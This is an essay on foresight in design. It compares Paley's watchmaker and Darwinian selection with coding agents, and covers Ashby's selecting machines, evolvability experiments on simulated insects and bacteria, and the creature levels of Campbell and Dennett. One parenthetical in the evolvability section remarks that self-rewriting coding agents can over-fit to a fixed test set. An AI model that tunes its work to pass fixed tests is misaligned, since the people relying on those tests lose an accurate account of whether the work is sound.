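# Foresight in software that designs software, and what it implies about agency

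## What foresight means, and how software comes to write software

Programs now write and alter other programs, and sometimes alter parts of themselves. Engineers call many of these systems agents, a word that suggests foresight and purpose. Whether the systems deserve the word depends partly on how they arrive at what they make. People asked what a design reveals about the process behind it long before computers existed, most famously about a watch.

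The theologian William Paley argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that someone who finds a watch on a heath will see that its parts fit together for a purpose and conclude that it had a maker "who comprehended its construction, and designed its use". He applied the same reasoning to living things, and thought the eye proved a designer just as a telescope does. In 1859 Charles Darwin offered another explanation. If organisms vary in ways their offspring inherit, and some variations help them survive and reproduce, useful structures build up over many generations without anyone planning them. The biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), said the difference was foresight. A watchmaker plans the cogs and springs with a future use in mind, whereas natural selection "has no vision, no foresight, no sight at all".

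Paley and Dawkins agree about watchmakers. They part over the step from good design to a designer who looked ahead, and if Dawkins is right about that step, a well-made program is no proof that whatever wrote it foresaw anything. It is no proof of the opposite either. One has to look at the process. (Even the point on which the two agree has its critics: the psychologist Edward Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, argues that people, too, arrived at many of their inventions by trial and selection, with no picture of the final product.)

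### Three marks of foresight

From here on, a system has foresight if it meets three criteria: it chooses among options, it bases the choice on a representation of what each option would lead to, and it chooses before observing the result.

1. The choice depends on a representation of what each option would do. The representation might be a sketch, a calculation or a pattern of activity in a network. "Depends" means that if the representation were different, the choice would be too.
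2. The choice comes before the result.
3. The choice changes appropriately when the expected conditions change, and this includes conditions that the process has never met before.

Whether the second mark is present depends on which result is meant. Dawkins mentions that wing specialists can predict how a wing will behave in turbulence only by examining a model in a wind tunnel or a computer simulation. They see the model's result before the aircraft has left the ground, so the test gives them foresight about the flight but not about the test itself. Much the same is true of a programmer who runs new code on a few examples before releasing it.

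Luck and habit can both look like foresight. Dawkins owned a bicycle lock with 4,096 positions, of which only 1207 opened it. A thief who spins the wheels once and hits 1207 has chosen before seeing the result, but the choice wasn't based on any prediction of what that number would do. The thief was lucky, at odds of one in 4,096. A more patient thief could try the positions in order and would need about 2,048 tries on average. If the lock also clicked whenever one of its four eight-position wheels was set correctly, the thief could set the wheels one at a time and would never need more than 32 tries. Even this requires no foresight, only blind variation and selection. Blind variation means producing new variants without information about which of them will succeed, and selection means keeping or dropping variants according to how they have already performed.

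The next day the thief dials 1207 straight away. This is hindsight stored as a habit, but an observer would find it hard to distinguish from foresight, because the thief makes the right choice before seeing the result. The difference shows when the owner changes the combination and the thief keeps dialling 1207. A thief who knows that the owner always uses family birthdays, and that the bicycle now belongs to a sister born on 3 May, shows foresight by trying 0305 on a lock that nobody has yet attempted.

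Both of the last two thieves rely on the past, as any forecast must, but one has stored what to do, while the other has stored something about how the world works and calculates what to do from it. Many real cases fall between these two. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has a graded measure for part of this range, called sightedness, the degree to which a variant was likely to be produced because it was already known to be useful. Blind processes can also come to look prepared, because a lineage may gain evolvability, the capacity to produce variants that are useful for selection.

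None of the three marks of foresight refers to consciousness. Dawkins's wording links the two (the watchmaker has a "mind's eye", and natural selection is "unconscious" as well as blind), but something can have foresight without being conscious. A chess program calculates the positions that each legal move could lead to, picks a move before the opponent replies, and does this in positions that have never occurred in an earlier game. It has foresight about chess, whether or not it is conscious.

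### Two digits or four

Suppose in 1975 a firm needs a program that stores its customers' years of birth and works out their ages. The program can store 1940 as "1940" or as "40". The short form saves two characters per customer, which matters when storage is expensive, and it gives the right age: 75 − 40 = 35. In 2000 the same subtraction gives 00 − 40 = −40.

A blind process would generate versions with two-digit and four-digit years. In 1975 they all compute ages correctly and the two-digit versions take up less room, so selection keeps those, which are better by every result available at the time. Twenty-five years later the errors begin, and four-digit versions take over if the process still produces any. If the firm had kept a four-digit version all along, it would have got through the year 2000 by luck.

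A process that has learned from past failures can do better, but only once there are failures to learn from. In 2010, with a long record of broken date calculations to learn from, it would write four-digit years before this particular program had a chance to go wrong. If it has only learned a habit, though, it will make mistakes when circumstances change. It will still write four-digit years for a sensor that has room for only a few characters and will be scrapped in six months, even though two digits would do. Nor will a rule about years help with a warehouse that numbers its parcels from 00000 to 99999 and ships 400 a day, where the same kind of mistake means the numbers run out after 250 days.

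A process with foresight could work out in 1975 how many digits to use for the year, before any failure had been recorded. It would need some representation of how long the program will stay in use and what the subtraction gives after 1999, and it would weigh that against the cost of storage. It would pick four digits if the firm expects to keep the program for thirty years, and two if a replacement is due in 1980. It would also do the warehouse sum.

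A programmer who used two-digit years in 1975 may have foreseen the year-2000 problem and judged, perhaps rightly, that the saving was worth it, so a two-digit date does not by itself show that nobody looked ahead. All three processes can produce the same line of code, but they differ in which choice they would have led to under other conditions. That difference is harder to test in today's language models, because the year-2000 problem appears so often in their training text that a model that chooses four digits may only be repeating what it learned.

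### The parts of a system that writes code

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Source code is text, so a language model can write programs too. The model's calculation uses a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which no engineer sets by hand.

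Training sets the model's parameters. It shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, the model attempts whole tasks, and training makes outputs that scored well more likely. For code, the score often comes from running the program and checking what it does.

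On its own, a language model only produces text. Engineers put it to work by surrounding it with an ordinary program, the scaffold, which holds its instructions (prompts), its tools, its memory and the control logic that determines what happens next. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, writing and executing code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all agents as this pairing of model and scaffold, and sorts self-improving systems by which of the two they change. Changes to the scaffold are usually quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to the model's parameters.

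Researchers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A benchmark might contain a hundred known bugs, each with tests that pass only once the bug is gone.

An overnight run at Google shows the parts working together. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) had Google's language model look for causes of slowness in a toolkit of about 205,000 lines, with nearly 800 files and nearly 17,000 small automatic tests. It ran unattended for 11 hours, and the engineers then reviewed six of its optimizations, releasing two and rejecting four. Preparing a long session in memory now takes about 40% less time, and loading the package from cold is 21% faster.

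### Where the designing happens

Several different processes had a hand in those two changes, and any of them might or might not involve foresight.

Human engineers wrote the original toolkit, the prompts and the rule files for the run, and they made the final choice. People easily overlook how much design that choice involves. For example, EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues cite the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's judgement that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed the unproductive rules by hand.

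Training is also a level of design, since it produced the model. The measured error indicates which way to shift each parameter, so training isn't quite blind variation. But that information concerns only examples the process has already scored. Nothing in the basic procedure represents the toolkit the model will be working on a year later.

If any part of the software has foresight in the full sense, it seems most likely to be the model that writes the code, because the model may represent what an edit would do before any tool runs it. It may also be reproducing edits that usually worked in the past.

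Some systems also have an outer program, which collects many candidates (proposed versions of a program that have not yet been adopted), runs each one, and keeps those that score best. The outer program can be very simple, because it uses only the results and doesn't need to model why one candidate beats another. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber published in 2003, is at the opposite extreme. It would rewrite its own code before any results were available, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

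It is hard to say exactly how much of the world's software is made this way. In April 2026, Google's chief executive said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In a survey by the software company Sonar, developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, in which 90% of developers used coding agents every week. These figures measure different things in different populations, as EconoTimes points out about Google's and Sonar's, so averaging them would not give a share for the whole industry.

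They also measure the share of code that AI writes, which is not the same as the share of decisions it makes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding agents raised productivity in writing code, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so human review became the bottleneck. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that some components of AI research are being automated but humans remain involved.

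### One question about two programs

Software called a "coding agent" may not be an agent in the philosophical sense, which is roughly something that acts for purposes of its own. People easily slip into describing a process as an agent when it gives good results. *Natural selection according to Darwin* recounts that Darwin, in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*, habitually wrote of natural selection as if it were an intelligent agent, "intently watching each slight alteration". His wording is not evidence that natural selection is one. Such language can still be useful, as in what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them.

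We also have to ask about foresight separately for the software that designs and the software it produces, because an answer for one doesn't carry over to the other. A watchmaker has foresight but makes watches that have none. Natural selection has no foresight, and it produced both the hinge of a clam, which has none either, and watchmakers, who do. Noble and Noble (2017) emphasize this last case in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?*, arguing that the ability to be a watchmaker must have evolved because the only watchmakers we know are organisms. They also make the much stronger claim that the agency of organisms steers evolution, but the argument here needs only the weaker claim. A coding agent that works out consequences may write a payroll routine that only adds up numbers, and a loop of random edits and tests could in principle produce a program that plans.

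In the essay *Evolution Sees!*, Tim Tyler argues that evolution is no longer blind. It began blind, he says, but then brains evolved and animals began choosing mates with some view of the consequences, and later engineers brought foresight into the making of new variants. The process as a whole now contains foresight because some of its parts have it. That seems right if breeders and engineers count as parts of evolution, and it doesn't affect Dawkins's point about mutation and natural selection. The disagreement is largely about what counts as part of the process, and the same question arises with software. An outer program that only compares scores has no foresight about the candidates, but the outer program together with the language model inside it might.

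In Google's overnight run, the designing software was Gemini 4 Argon with its scaffold, and the designed software was a toolkit that now loads faster. Developers use the toolkit to build agents, but hardly anyone would call the toolkit itself an agent.

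## How blind selection can prepare for events that have not happened

A chess program with a fast enough processor can beat the person who wrote it by looking further ahead. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine that looks only as few moves ahead as its designer could still win, by using better strategy than the designer had to give it.

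Ashby thought a chess-playing machine could develop a strategy that its designer didn't supply. The designer only has to provide a source of random changes to the way the machine plays and a rule for keeping the changes that win games. For example, a machine might look two moves ahead and score each position by adding up points for features such as an extra pawn or a rook on an open line. Most random changes to those points make it play worse, but occasionally one makes it win more often, and the machine keeps it. After enough games, it may give a high score to a pawn formation that leads to an advantage thirty moves later, far beyond what it or its designer can calculate. The score is high because that formation tended to win in earlier games.

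In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), Ashby argued that a machine can do more selecting than its designer, even though it selects only what it was built to select. In his example, he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green, a one-bit choice between two possibilities. His secretary then picks out Green's number from 50,000 others in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. Both have selected the same plumber, but the secretary has done most of the selecting. Similarly, someone who can only tell a won game from a lost one can start a process that sorts through far more strategies than they would ever think of.

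Random processes supply plenty of raw material for selection. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn of a colliding air molecule is read as a binary digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out any given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, and a false one just as often as a true one. The introduction to a reprint of his papers concludes that the true designer of a machine that selects from such material is the human designer together with the environment that sends it information. This undercuts one premise of arguments like Paley's, that a made thing can't contain more design than its maker put in.

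The main difficulty is time. A thousand components with a hundred possible settings each have 100 to the power 1,000 combinations, more than any machine could ever test. If the components can be tested one at a time, like the wheels of the bicycle lock that clicks, 100,000 tests are enough, which at one a second takes a little over a day. Knowledge from earlier problems also helps. In another of Ashby's examples, a searcher looks for a black square on a board. This takes about 3.6 tries on average if the black squares are scattered at random, but only about 2.4 if the searcher knows that they all lie in certain quarters of the board. Ashby's searcher starts with that knowledge, whereas a blind process would have to acquire it in a way that makes its later variants fall more often in the right quarter.

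### How selection changes later variation

Living things can store such knowledge in the way they develop. A mutation's effect on the body depends on development, the process in which genes switch one another on and off as the organism grows. If the same genes control both forelegs, one mutation can lengthen both, and a mutation that lengthens only the left one may be very rare. Development therefore makes some changes to the body easy and others nearly impossible. Organisms inherit their way of developing, so selection can alter that too. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting loop, in which selection changes the supply of variants that it will later act on.

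Selection can't favour a trait for benefits that haven't arrived yet, so the conventional view, as Watson and colleagues report it, is that evolution cannot produce adaptations for an environment it has not yet encountered. Unless something selects for long-term success, a change in development seems as likely to hamper later adaptation as to help it. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021), a paper on algorithms meant to increase evolvability in software, notes that biologists still debate whether natural selection causes evolvability to evolve or whether evolvability is a by-product of other mechanisms.

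A crude way to become more evolvable is to mutate more, which yields more good variants but also many more bad ones. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) instead examines "smarter" variability, in which the variants themselves have a useful structure. It compares this with generalisation in learning, which means performing well on cases that were not among the examples. A child who has learned to multiply, rather than only memorised that 7 × 8 is 56, can work out 7 × 9. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that the link between evolution and learning is formal and not just a figure of speech. If they are right, machine learning results about when systems generalise should also predict when evolution does.

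### Three patterns out of eight

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation of this. The simulated organisms resemble insects with four parts (antennae, forewings, hindwings and a tail), each of which can be present or absent. Four two-valued features describe each part, giving 16 possible settings. One setting produces the complete part, and reversing all four values makes the part absent. The other 14 settings are mixtures that no environment favours.

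The genotype has two parts. The first, G, sets how active each gene is in the embryo. The second, B, is a table of how strongly each gene raises or lowers the activity of the others. During development, the genes start at the activity levels in G and act on one another through B, and the resulting pattern is the adult. Depending on B, many different embryos may grow into the same adult.

An environment is simply a target pattern, S. The fitness of an adult with pattern P is

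fitness = ½(1 + P·S/N) − λ × (cost of the connections in B)

where N is the number of features. With every feature coded as +1 or −1, P·S is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, so the first term is just the fraction of features that match the target. The number λ sets how much connections cost, and in the first runs they cost nothing.

In each generation the program mutates G slightly, sometimes makes much smaller changes to B, grows the mutant and compares it with its parent in the current environment. The mutant replaces its parent if it is fitter and is discarded otherwise. After K generations the target changes. There is only one lineage, so more evolvable lineages cannot outcompete less evolvable ones, and a change to B must improve fitness immediately to survive.

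The class contains eight targets, all combinations of the same four parts, but the population was exposed to only three. To test what information B contained, Kouvaris and colleagues then froze it, generated 5,000 random embryos and looked at the adults they grew into. If B contained no useful information, most of the adults would be jumbles. If it stored only the past targets, the adults would be those three insects, and if it stored what the targets have in common, all eight would appear.

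The outcome depended heavily on how often the target changed, though no rate produced the whole class. When the target changed every two generations, the population settled on a single insect that matched none of the three targets but had the most common state among them for each part. When it changed only every four million generations, the population got stuck on the first target. At intermediate rates, such as once every 40,000 generations, the embryos grew into all three target insects and, less often, into three that had never been selected.

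The trouble was over-fitting. As the simulation went on, the match to the three familiar environments kept improving, while the match to the full set of eight improved at first and then got worse. Machine learning has long had the same problem. A model that trains for too long on the same examples starts to store their accidents along with whatever they have in common. (Coding agents that rewrite themselves to pass a fixed set of tests run this risk too.)

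An accidental correlation arises if, for example, forewings and tail are both present or both absent in two of the three environments, but only one of them is present in the third. If agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1, their correlation is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or one third. Features within the same part go together in every environment. A connection between the genes for forewings and those for the tail helps in two environments and hurts in the third, so it helps a little on average, and selection will gradually build it. The connection then makes some of the unseen insects hard to produce.

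Kouvaris and colleagues tried three remedies borrowed from machine learning. First they added random noise to the target in every generation, so that the organisms couldn't fit its details exactly. This helped somewhat, but only postponed the over-fitting. Next they penalized connections in proportion to the square of their strength. That kept the match to the eight insects from getting worse, although it never became very good. A squared penalty is tiny for weak connections, so many weak, accidental ones can survive it. Finally they penalized connections in proportion to strength itself, which pushes weak ones all the way to zero. The error on the full class then fell to zero, and the random embryos grew into all eight insects, including one that networks evolved under the other two remedies could not produce.

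With B frozen and only G free to evolve, the networks that had evolved under the plain charge also reached new targets in fewer generations than the rest.

A penalty on connections assumes, though, that the parts of the world vary independently, and in this simulation they do. If forewings and tail had happened to agree in all three environments, the coincidence would have been indistinguishable from a rule, and no penalty could have removed it. The size of the penalty also matters. At λ = 0.22 the result was perfect, but at 0.4 the networks learned nothing useful. Kouvaris and colleagues acknowledge that such biases have to suit the problem, and I think a problem with eight patterns built from four clean parts suits this one very well.

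### Bacteria that had to keep switching

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a three-year experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One form of the bacterium makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of still liquid, and another makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. A mat favours mutants that don't make cellulose. Those mutants use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours cells that can build a new mat at the surface.

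The researchers ran four groups of eight lineages. They started each tube from a single colony of one form, waited six days for mat-builders or three for the others, and looked for mutants of the opposite form. If they found any, they used one mutant colony to start the next tube, where the lineage had to switch back. If they found none, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

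Selection therefore favored cells that grew well within a tube, whatever their mutations, and lineages that could make the next switch between tubes. Two mutations can help a cell grow equally well now but differ greatly in how easily its descendants can make that switch. For instance, a cell can stop making cellulose through a mutation that wrecks the machinery for making it, but its descendants will then have great trouble starting again.

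One group suffered a mass extinction at the 48th switch. In two others, the lineages that took over had lost genes for repairing DNA and mutated about 300 times faster across the whole genome, which is a crude way to become evolvable. The remaining group evolved a more precise mechanism in a gene that limits cellulose production. When cells copy this gene, they sometimes duplicate a sequence of seven DNA letters by mistake. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters shift how everything after them is read. The gene stops working and the cell makes cellulose. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because the total of 21 extra letters is divisible by three. Extra copies of the sequence also make these copying mistakes more frequent.

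Mutations of this kind in this gene became about 10,000 times more frequent than in the ancestor, with no rise in the general mutation rate. As switching through the repeat became established, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. Before the repeat arose, mutations had turned the gene off and on in various ways, and several of those that turned it back on did so by making the cell read it more often. Each spread because it helped the cells at the time, but the more frequent reading also made the copying errors more likely, which helped the repeat to arise later.

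A follow-up experiment by Barnett and colleagues separates the two levels. They founded 32 lineages from a mat-builder with one extra copy of the sequence, using populations 30 times smaller and allowing only a day for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those died at the second. The lineages that lasted had gained copies instead. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. Both solutions gave the cells the form they needed on the first day, so the difference between them showed only in the later extinctions.

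The paper says that the gene "appears to anticipate environmental change", and this wording is apt. Mutations are now frequent at the one spot where the next change will be needed, but nothing in the cell detects that a change is coming. The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), a press release about the experiment, goes further, saying that the results challenge the long-held view that evolution operates without foresight. The paper itself still calls natural selection a blind process, and its evidence does not support the press release's stronger claim.

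The bacteria also had an easier task than the simulated insects in one respect. Their mutable gene prepared them for two conditions that kept recurring, while the insects' connections prepared them for combinations that had never occurred. Barnett and colleagues concede that their regime was contrived and that such strict selection on lineages is probably uncommon in nature. They expect it mainly in disease-causing bacteria, which must repeatedly evade immune systems and carry many mutable sequences of this kind.

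### Whether bigger networks generalise better

Frank (2026) takes the comparison with machine learning much further in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*. An animal's nervous system might respond to the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or to features that all snakes share. If it responds to the shared features, one adaptation covers snakes that the lineage has never encountered. Frank's "great leap" is the point where a lineage stops collecting narrow solutions and begins to accumulate broad ones, and he thinks the size of its regulatory networks causes this shift.

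His reason is a pattern called double descent. As engineers add parameters to a model, its error on new cases first falls, then rises as the model begins to memorise its training data. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit that data exactly, then falls again. At the peak, the model can fit the data, including its accidental patterns, in essentially only one way. A much larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find the smooth, simple ones because they take up more of the space of possible parameter settings.

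In Frank's analogy, regulatory connections correspond to the parameters, the history of selection to the training data, and new environments to the test. It follows that yeast should generalise more than bacteria, and many-celled organisms more than yeast. Older circuits should also generalise better than recently evolved ones. Frank presents no new data to support these predictions.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) suggests how this might be compatible with the work of Kouvaris and colleagues, who got the best results by penalizing connections. It notes that larger models can be more compressible after the second descent, which means that a shorter description can specify what they have learned. A network can therefore have many connections available and still arrive at a simple solution.

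Some of the conflict remains. Sixteen features allow 256 connections, while three target patterns contain only 48 values, so by a simple count the insects' network already had more parameters than data. It still over-fitted until the simulation penalised connections. Frank could answer that the network was too small, or that it needed longer to reach the second descent. Kouvaris and colleagues varied the noise and the penalty rather than the network's size, so we can't tell from their runs whether he would be right. Frank also says that biology tends not to penalise complexity strongly. If so, the remedy that worked best in the simulation may be weak in nature, and evolution's ability to generalise depends a good deal on whether mutation and selection favour simple solutions, as gradient-based training does.

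### Foresight or stored hindsight

Both the insects' connections and the bacterial repeat are in place before the environment changes, so in a sense they meet the requirement that a choice come before its result. But they determine only which variants are likely to appear, and survival still depends on how each variant performs.

Neither the bacteria nor the insects represent what a given variant would lead to. The bacteria resemble a thief who knows two combinations that have worked and tries them in turn. The insects are more like a thief who has opened three of a family's locks, noticed that every combination was a date, and now tries only dates. This thief doesn't know which date opens which lock, but will open the family's other locks sooner than someone who tries every combination, even if those locks use dates the thief has not seen.

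The bacteria do worst on the remaining mark of foresight, which is changing a choice when expected conditions change. If the researchers had planned to stop the alternation the following week, the bacteria would have kept mutating at the same spot just as fast. When the researchers did change the schedule, the number of repeats rose only because lineages with too few repeats died.

This can arguably still be called foresight in a weak sense, since the preparation comes before it is needed and works better than chance. In the simulation, it works even for environments that played no part in producing it, because the connections contain information about how the environments are built. Kouvaris and colleagues write that selection could "anticipate" new situations, with the word in quotation marks, and add that learning systems do not really see into the future either.

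One reply is that this preparation comes entirely from past environments, so it helps only while the future shares their structure. A ninth environment might favour one of the jumbles, such as a half-formed wing. Before any evolution, random embryos produced every pattern, including the half-formed wing, about equally often. After the population evolved under the simple penalty on connections, its embryos produced almost nothing except complete parts, so it would be less prepared for this environment than a population that had not evolved. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning largely overlooks this kind of problem, which they describe as robustness to "a qualitatively unknown future".

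People's foresight also depends on the past. Ashby mentions the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams, who calculated the position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They relied on Newton's law of gravitation, which rested on earlier observations and happened to hold well enough for a planet nobody had identified. Le Verrier later used the same method on irregularities in Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet closer to the Sun. No such planet exists, and explaining Mercury's orbit required Einstein's theory of gravity. If depending on the past means that the insects lack foresight, then Le Verrier also lacked it, even when he correctly predicted Neptune.

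The psychologist Donald Campbell held that anyone who goes beyond what is already known must go blindly. Gary Cziko compares scientists to someone groping for a light switch in a dark room, who finds the wall, then the moulding along which the switch lies, and so has less and less space to search. *Evolution Sees!* quotes both and objects that they have changed the meaning of "blind", since astronomers aren't blind just because they cannot see the far side of the Moon. The objection seems fair, and it applies to the simulated insects too. Mutation in the simulation is blind to what any gene should be, but the resulting bodies come from a narrowed range of possibilities, like the space left to Cziko's searcher after finding the wall.

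*Evolution Sees!* bases its case on the predictions that animals and engineers make. It considers whether these might cancel out, as when squirrels in one hemisphere prepare for winter while those in the other respond to spring, and argues that predictions about different places can't be averaged. That is right, but a squirrel's prediction is about its own winter, so it gives evolution foresight about winters but not about which mutations squirrels will need in ten thousand years.

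Unlike the simulated insects, Le Verrier had a way to apply stored knowledge to the case at hand. He calculated a position in the sky from the irregularities of one orbit, and different irregularities would have given a different position. The insects' network produces the same range of bodies whichever environment comes next.

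## What the foresight of a human designer consists of

Someone buying a piano can stand in the shop and imagine moving the sofa off the back wall to make room, remember that a piano there would block the bookcase, and picture another arrangement, all without lifting any furniture. Le Verrier did the same sort of thing on a larger scale when he worked out where Neptune would be before anyone looked. In *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, Gary Cziko uses an example like the piano to explain Campbell's view that such foresight is trial and error carried out on a substitute for the world.

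### Trial and error on a substitute

In a theory he set out in 1960 and extended in 1974, Campbell claimed that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and what he called selective retention, which means keeping the variants that work. Eyes, memories and habits spare people most of this blind trial and error. Campbell held that these shortcuts are themselves products of earlier blind variation and selection and, more controversially, that each one still contains a blind search of its own, though one that takes less effort.

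Cziko illustrates the idea with a blind man looking for the way out of a strange house. Using only his hands, he has to feel along the walls, and he may trip over a chair or fall down the stairs. With a long cane, he can find some obstacles before he reaches them. A device that turned distance into a musical pitch would let him search the whole room from one spot. He would still be blind and still have to search, but his mistakes would do him much less harm. Campbell similarly thought of vision as a substitute for walking into things.

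Campbell thought that animals, too, could search in their heads. Between 1913 and 1920, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler set chimpanzees and other animals problems such as getting round a barrier to food by first moving away from the food. Chickens succeeded only when their frantic running happened to take them where they could see the way round. Chimpanzees often stopped, seemed to consider the problem, and then carried out the whole solution without a break. Campbell thought they were doing their trial and error mentally during the pause.

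Nobody can watch ideas fail during a pause, and Köhler himself explained the behaviour as insight, a sudden reorganisation of what the animal sees. But he admitted that insight left something unexplained. One of his puzzles for people shows a rectangle with one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circumference, and asks for the length of the diagonal between the other two corners. The answer becomes obvious once someone draws the second diagonal, which is a radius of the circle, because the two diagonals of a rectangle are equal. Köhler asked why anyone would draw that line before knowing what it would show. Cziko, following Campbell, answers that the mind tries various ways of seeing the figure and keeps one that helps.

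Campbell's "blind" search need not be random, so it includes the thief who tries the bicycle lock's positions in order. Campbell also wrote that real gains in knowledge go "beyond the limits of foresight". As the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner (2009) points out in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, he meant prescience, or already knowing the answer. Designers can lack prescience and still have foresight in the sense that the piano buyer does, by comparing imagined outcomes before acting.

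### What a mistake costs

Campbell arranged his knowledge processes in eleven levels, from genetic adaptation up to science. Dennett's version, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), has four, which differ in what varies, what selects among the variants, and what happens when a variant fails. Four creatures that each come across a poisonous red berry can illustrate the differences.

The lowest level consists of Darwinian creatures, whose genes fix how they behave. Some are born eating red berries and others are born avoiding them. The variants are whole inherited designs, and survival and reproduction determine which ones persist. A creature whose design fails dies without learning anything, though its species may eventually change.

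Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, vary their actions within a single lifetime, and reward and punishment select which actions they repeat. One that eats a poisonous red berry and feels sick avoids red berries from then on, so a mistake may cause no more than a stomach ache. Nausea stands in for natural selection here by steering the animal away from things that tended to kill its ancestors. A strong enough poison, though, still kills the animal the first time it eats the berry.

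A Popperian creature imagines an action before taking it. If it has seen a bird eat the berry and drop dead, for example, it can predict that the same would happen to it. The variants are now imagined actions, and the creature uses an inner model of the world to select among them, so it can reject a bad idea after a moment's thought. Dennett named these creatures after the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that this kind of testing "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". If the model wrongly predicts that the berry is safe, the creature may eat it and be harmed, like a Skinnerian creature, or killed, like a Darwinian one.

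Gregorian creatures are named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who argued that tools both require intelligence and give it to their users. Their most important tools are words, diagrams, arithmetic and written records, most of which they got from others. A person can look the berry up in a field guide and benefit from other people's tests, some of which were fatal. The variations now include plans and arguments on paper, and calculation and other people's criticism help select among them. A plan that fails may only need to be crossed out. Some of this has simpler forms in other animals. Campbell mentions that apes avoid places where they have seen the dismembered bodies of other apes.

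Human designers work at all four levels, since they inherit reflexes, learn from being hurt, imagine consequences and write things down. According to the editors' introduction to Campbell's last paper, in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), he had come to think late in life that it was unhelpful to call genetic adaptations, the lowest level, knowledge, and he reserved the word for what perception, learning and science produce by a shorter route than selection through life and death.

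Dennett calls the ability to do something without understanding it "competence without comprehension". A Darwinian creature that avoids poison doesn't know why it does so. A lift controller stops at the right floors in a sensible order without understanding lifts, although its engineer understood them. He thinks comprehension comes in degrees and is made of simpler competences, so a Popperian creature could use an inner model well without being able to explain why the model works. A Gregorian creature can state its reasons, so others can look for mistakes in them.

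### Four fixes for one bug

Dennett's levels describe kinds of creature, but two people at the same level may know very different amounts about the change they are proposing. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, measures this with three numbers between 0 and 1, all taken from the proposer's own point of view:

- p is the initial probability that the proposer comes up with the variant.
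- u is its final utility, or how well it turns out to work.
- v is the proposer's prior knowledge of that utility.

The sightedness of a single variant is s = p × u × v. For a set of k variants, sightedness is the average:

S = (1/k) × (p₁u₁v₁ + p₂u₂v₂ + … + pₖuₖvₖ)

Suppose a shop's program adds up the sales for April one day at a time, but stops on reaching day 30 instead of after adding it. The total comes out too low. Someone lists four possible fixes:

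1. Start counting at day 0.
2. Round every sale up.
3. Stop after day 30.
4. Add an average day's sales to the total.

Only the third fix is right, so it has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. An ignorant proposer knows nothing about the fixes and picks one at random. A lucky proposer knows just as little but always picks the third item on any list. An informed proposer has read the code and seen that it never adds day 30. The table gives each proposer's score for the right fix.

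| Proposer | p | u | v | Sightedness (p × u × v) | Score if v is left out (p × u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lucky | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Informed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong fixes add nothing to the sum, because their utility is 0. The set therefore scores 0 for the ignorant and lucky proposers. For the informed proposer it scores 1/4, which seems low for someone who knew the answer. Simonton avoids this by counting only the ideas a person would actually produce. The informed proposer would produce only one, so k is 1 and S is 1.

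The last column shows why luck shouldn't count. Without v, the lucky proposer scores as high as the informed one. Simonton gives the example of a woman who habitually calls heads and doesn't know that the coin she is betting on is loaded towards heads. If the three proposers each tried a hundred similar bugs, with the right fix at a random place in each list, the lucky and ignorant ones would each be right about 25 times. The informed one would be right whenever reading the code revealed the fault.

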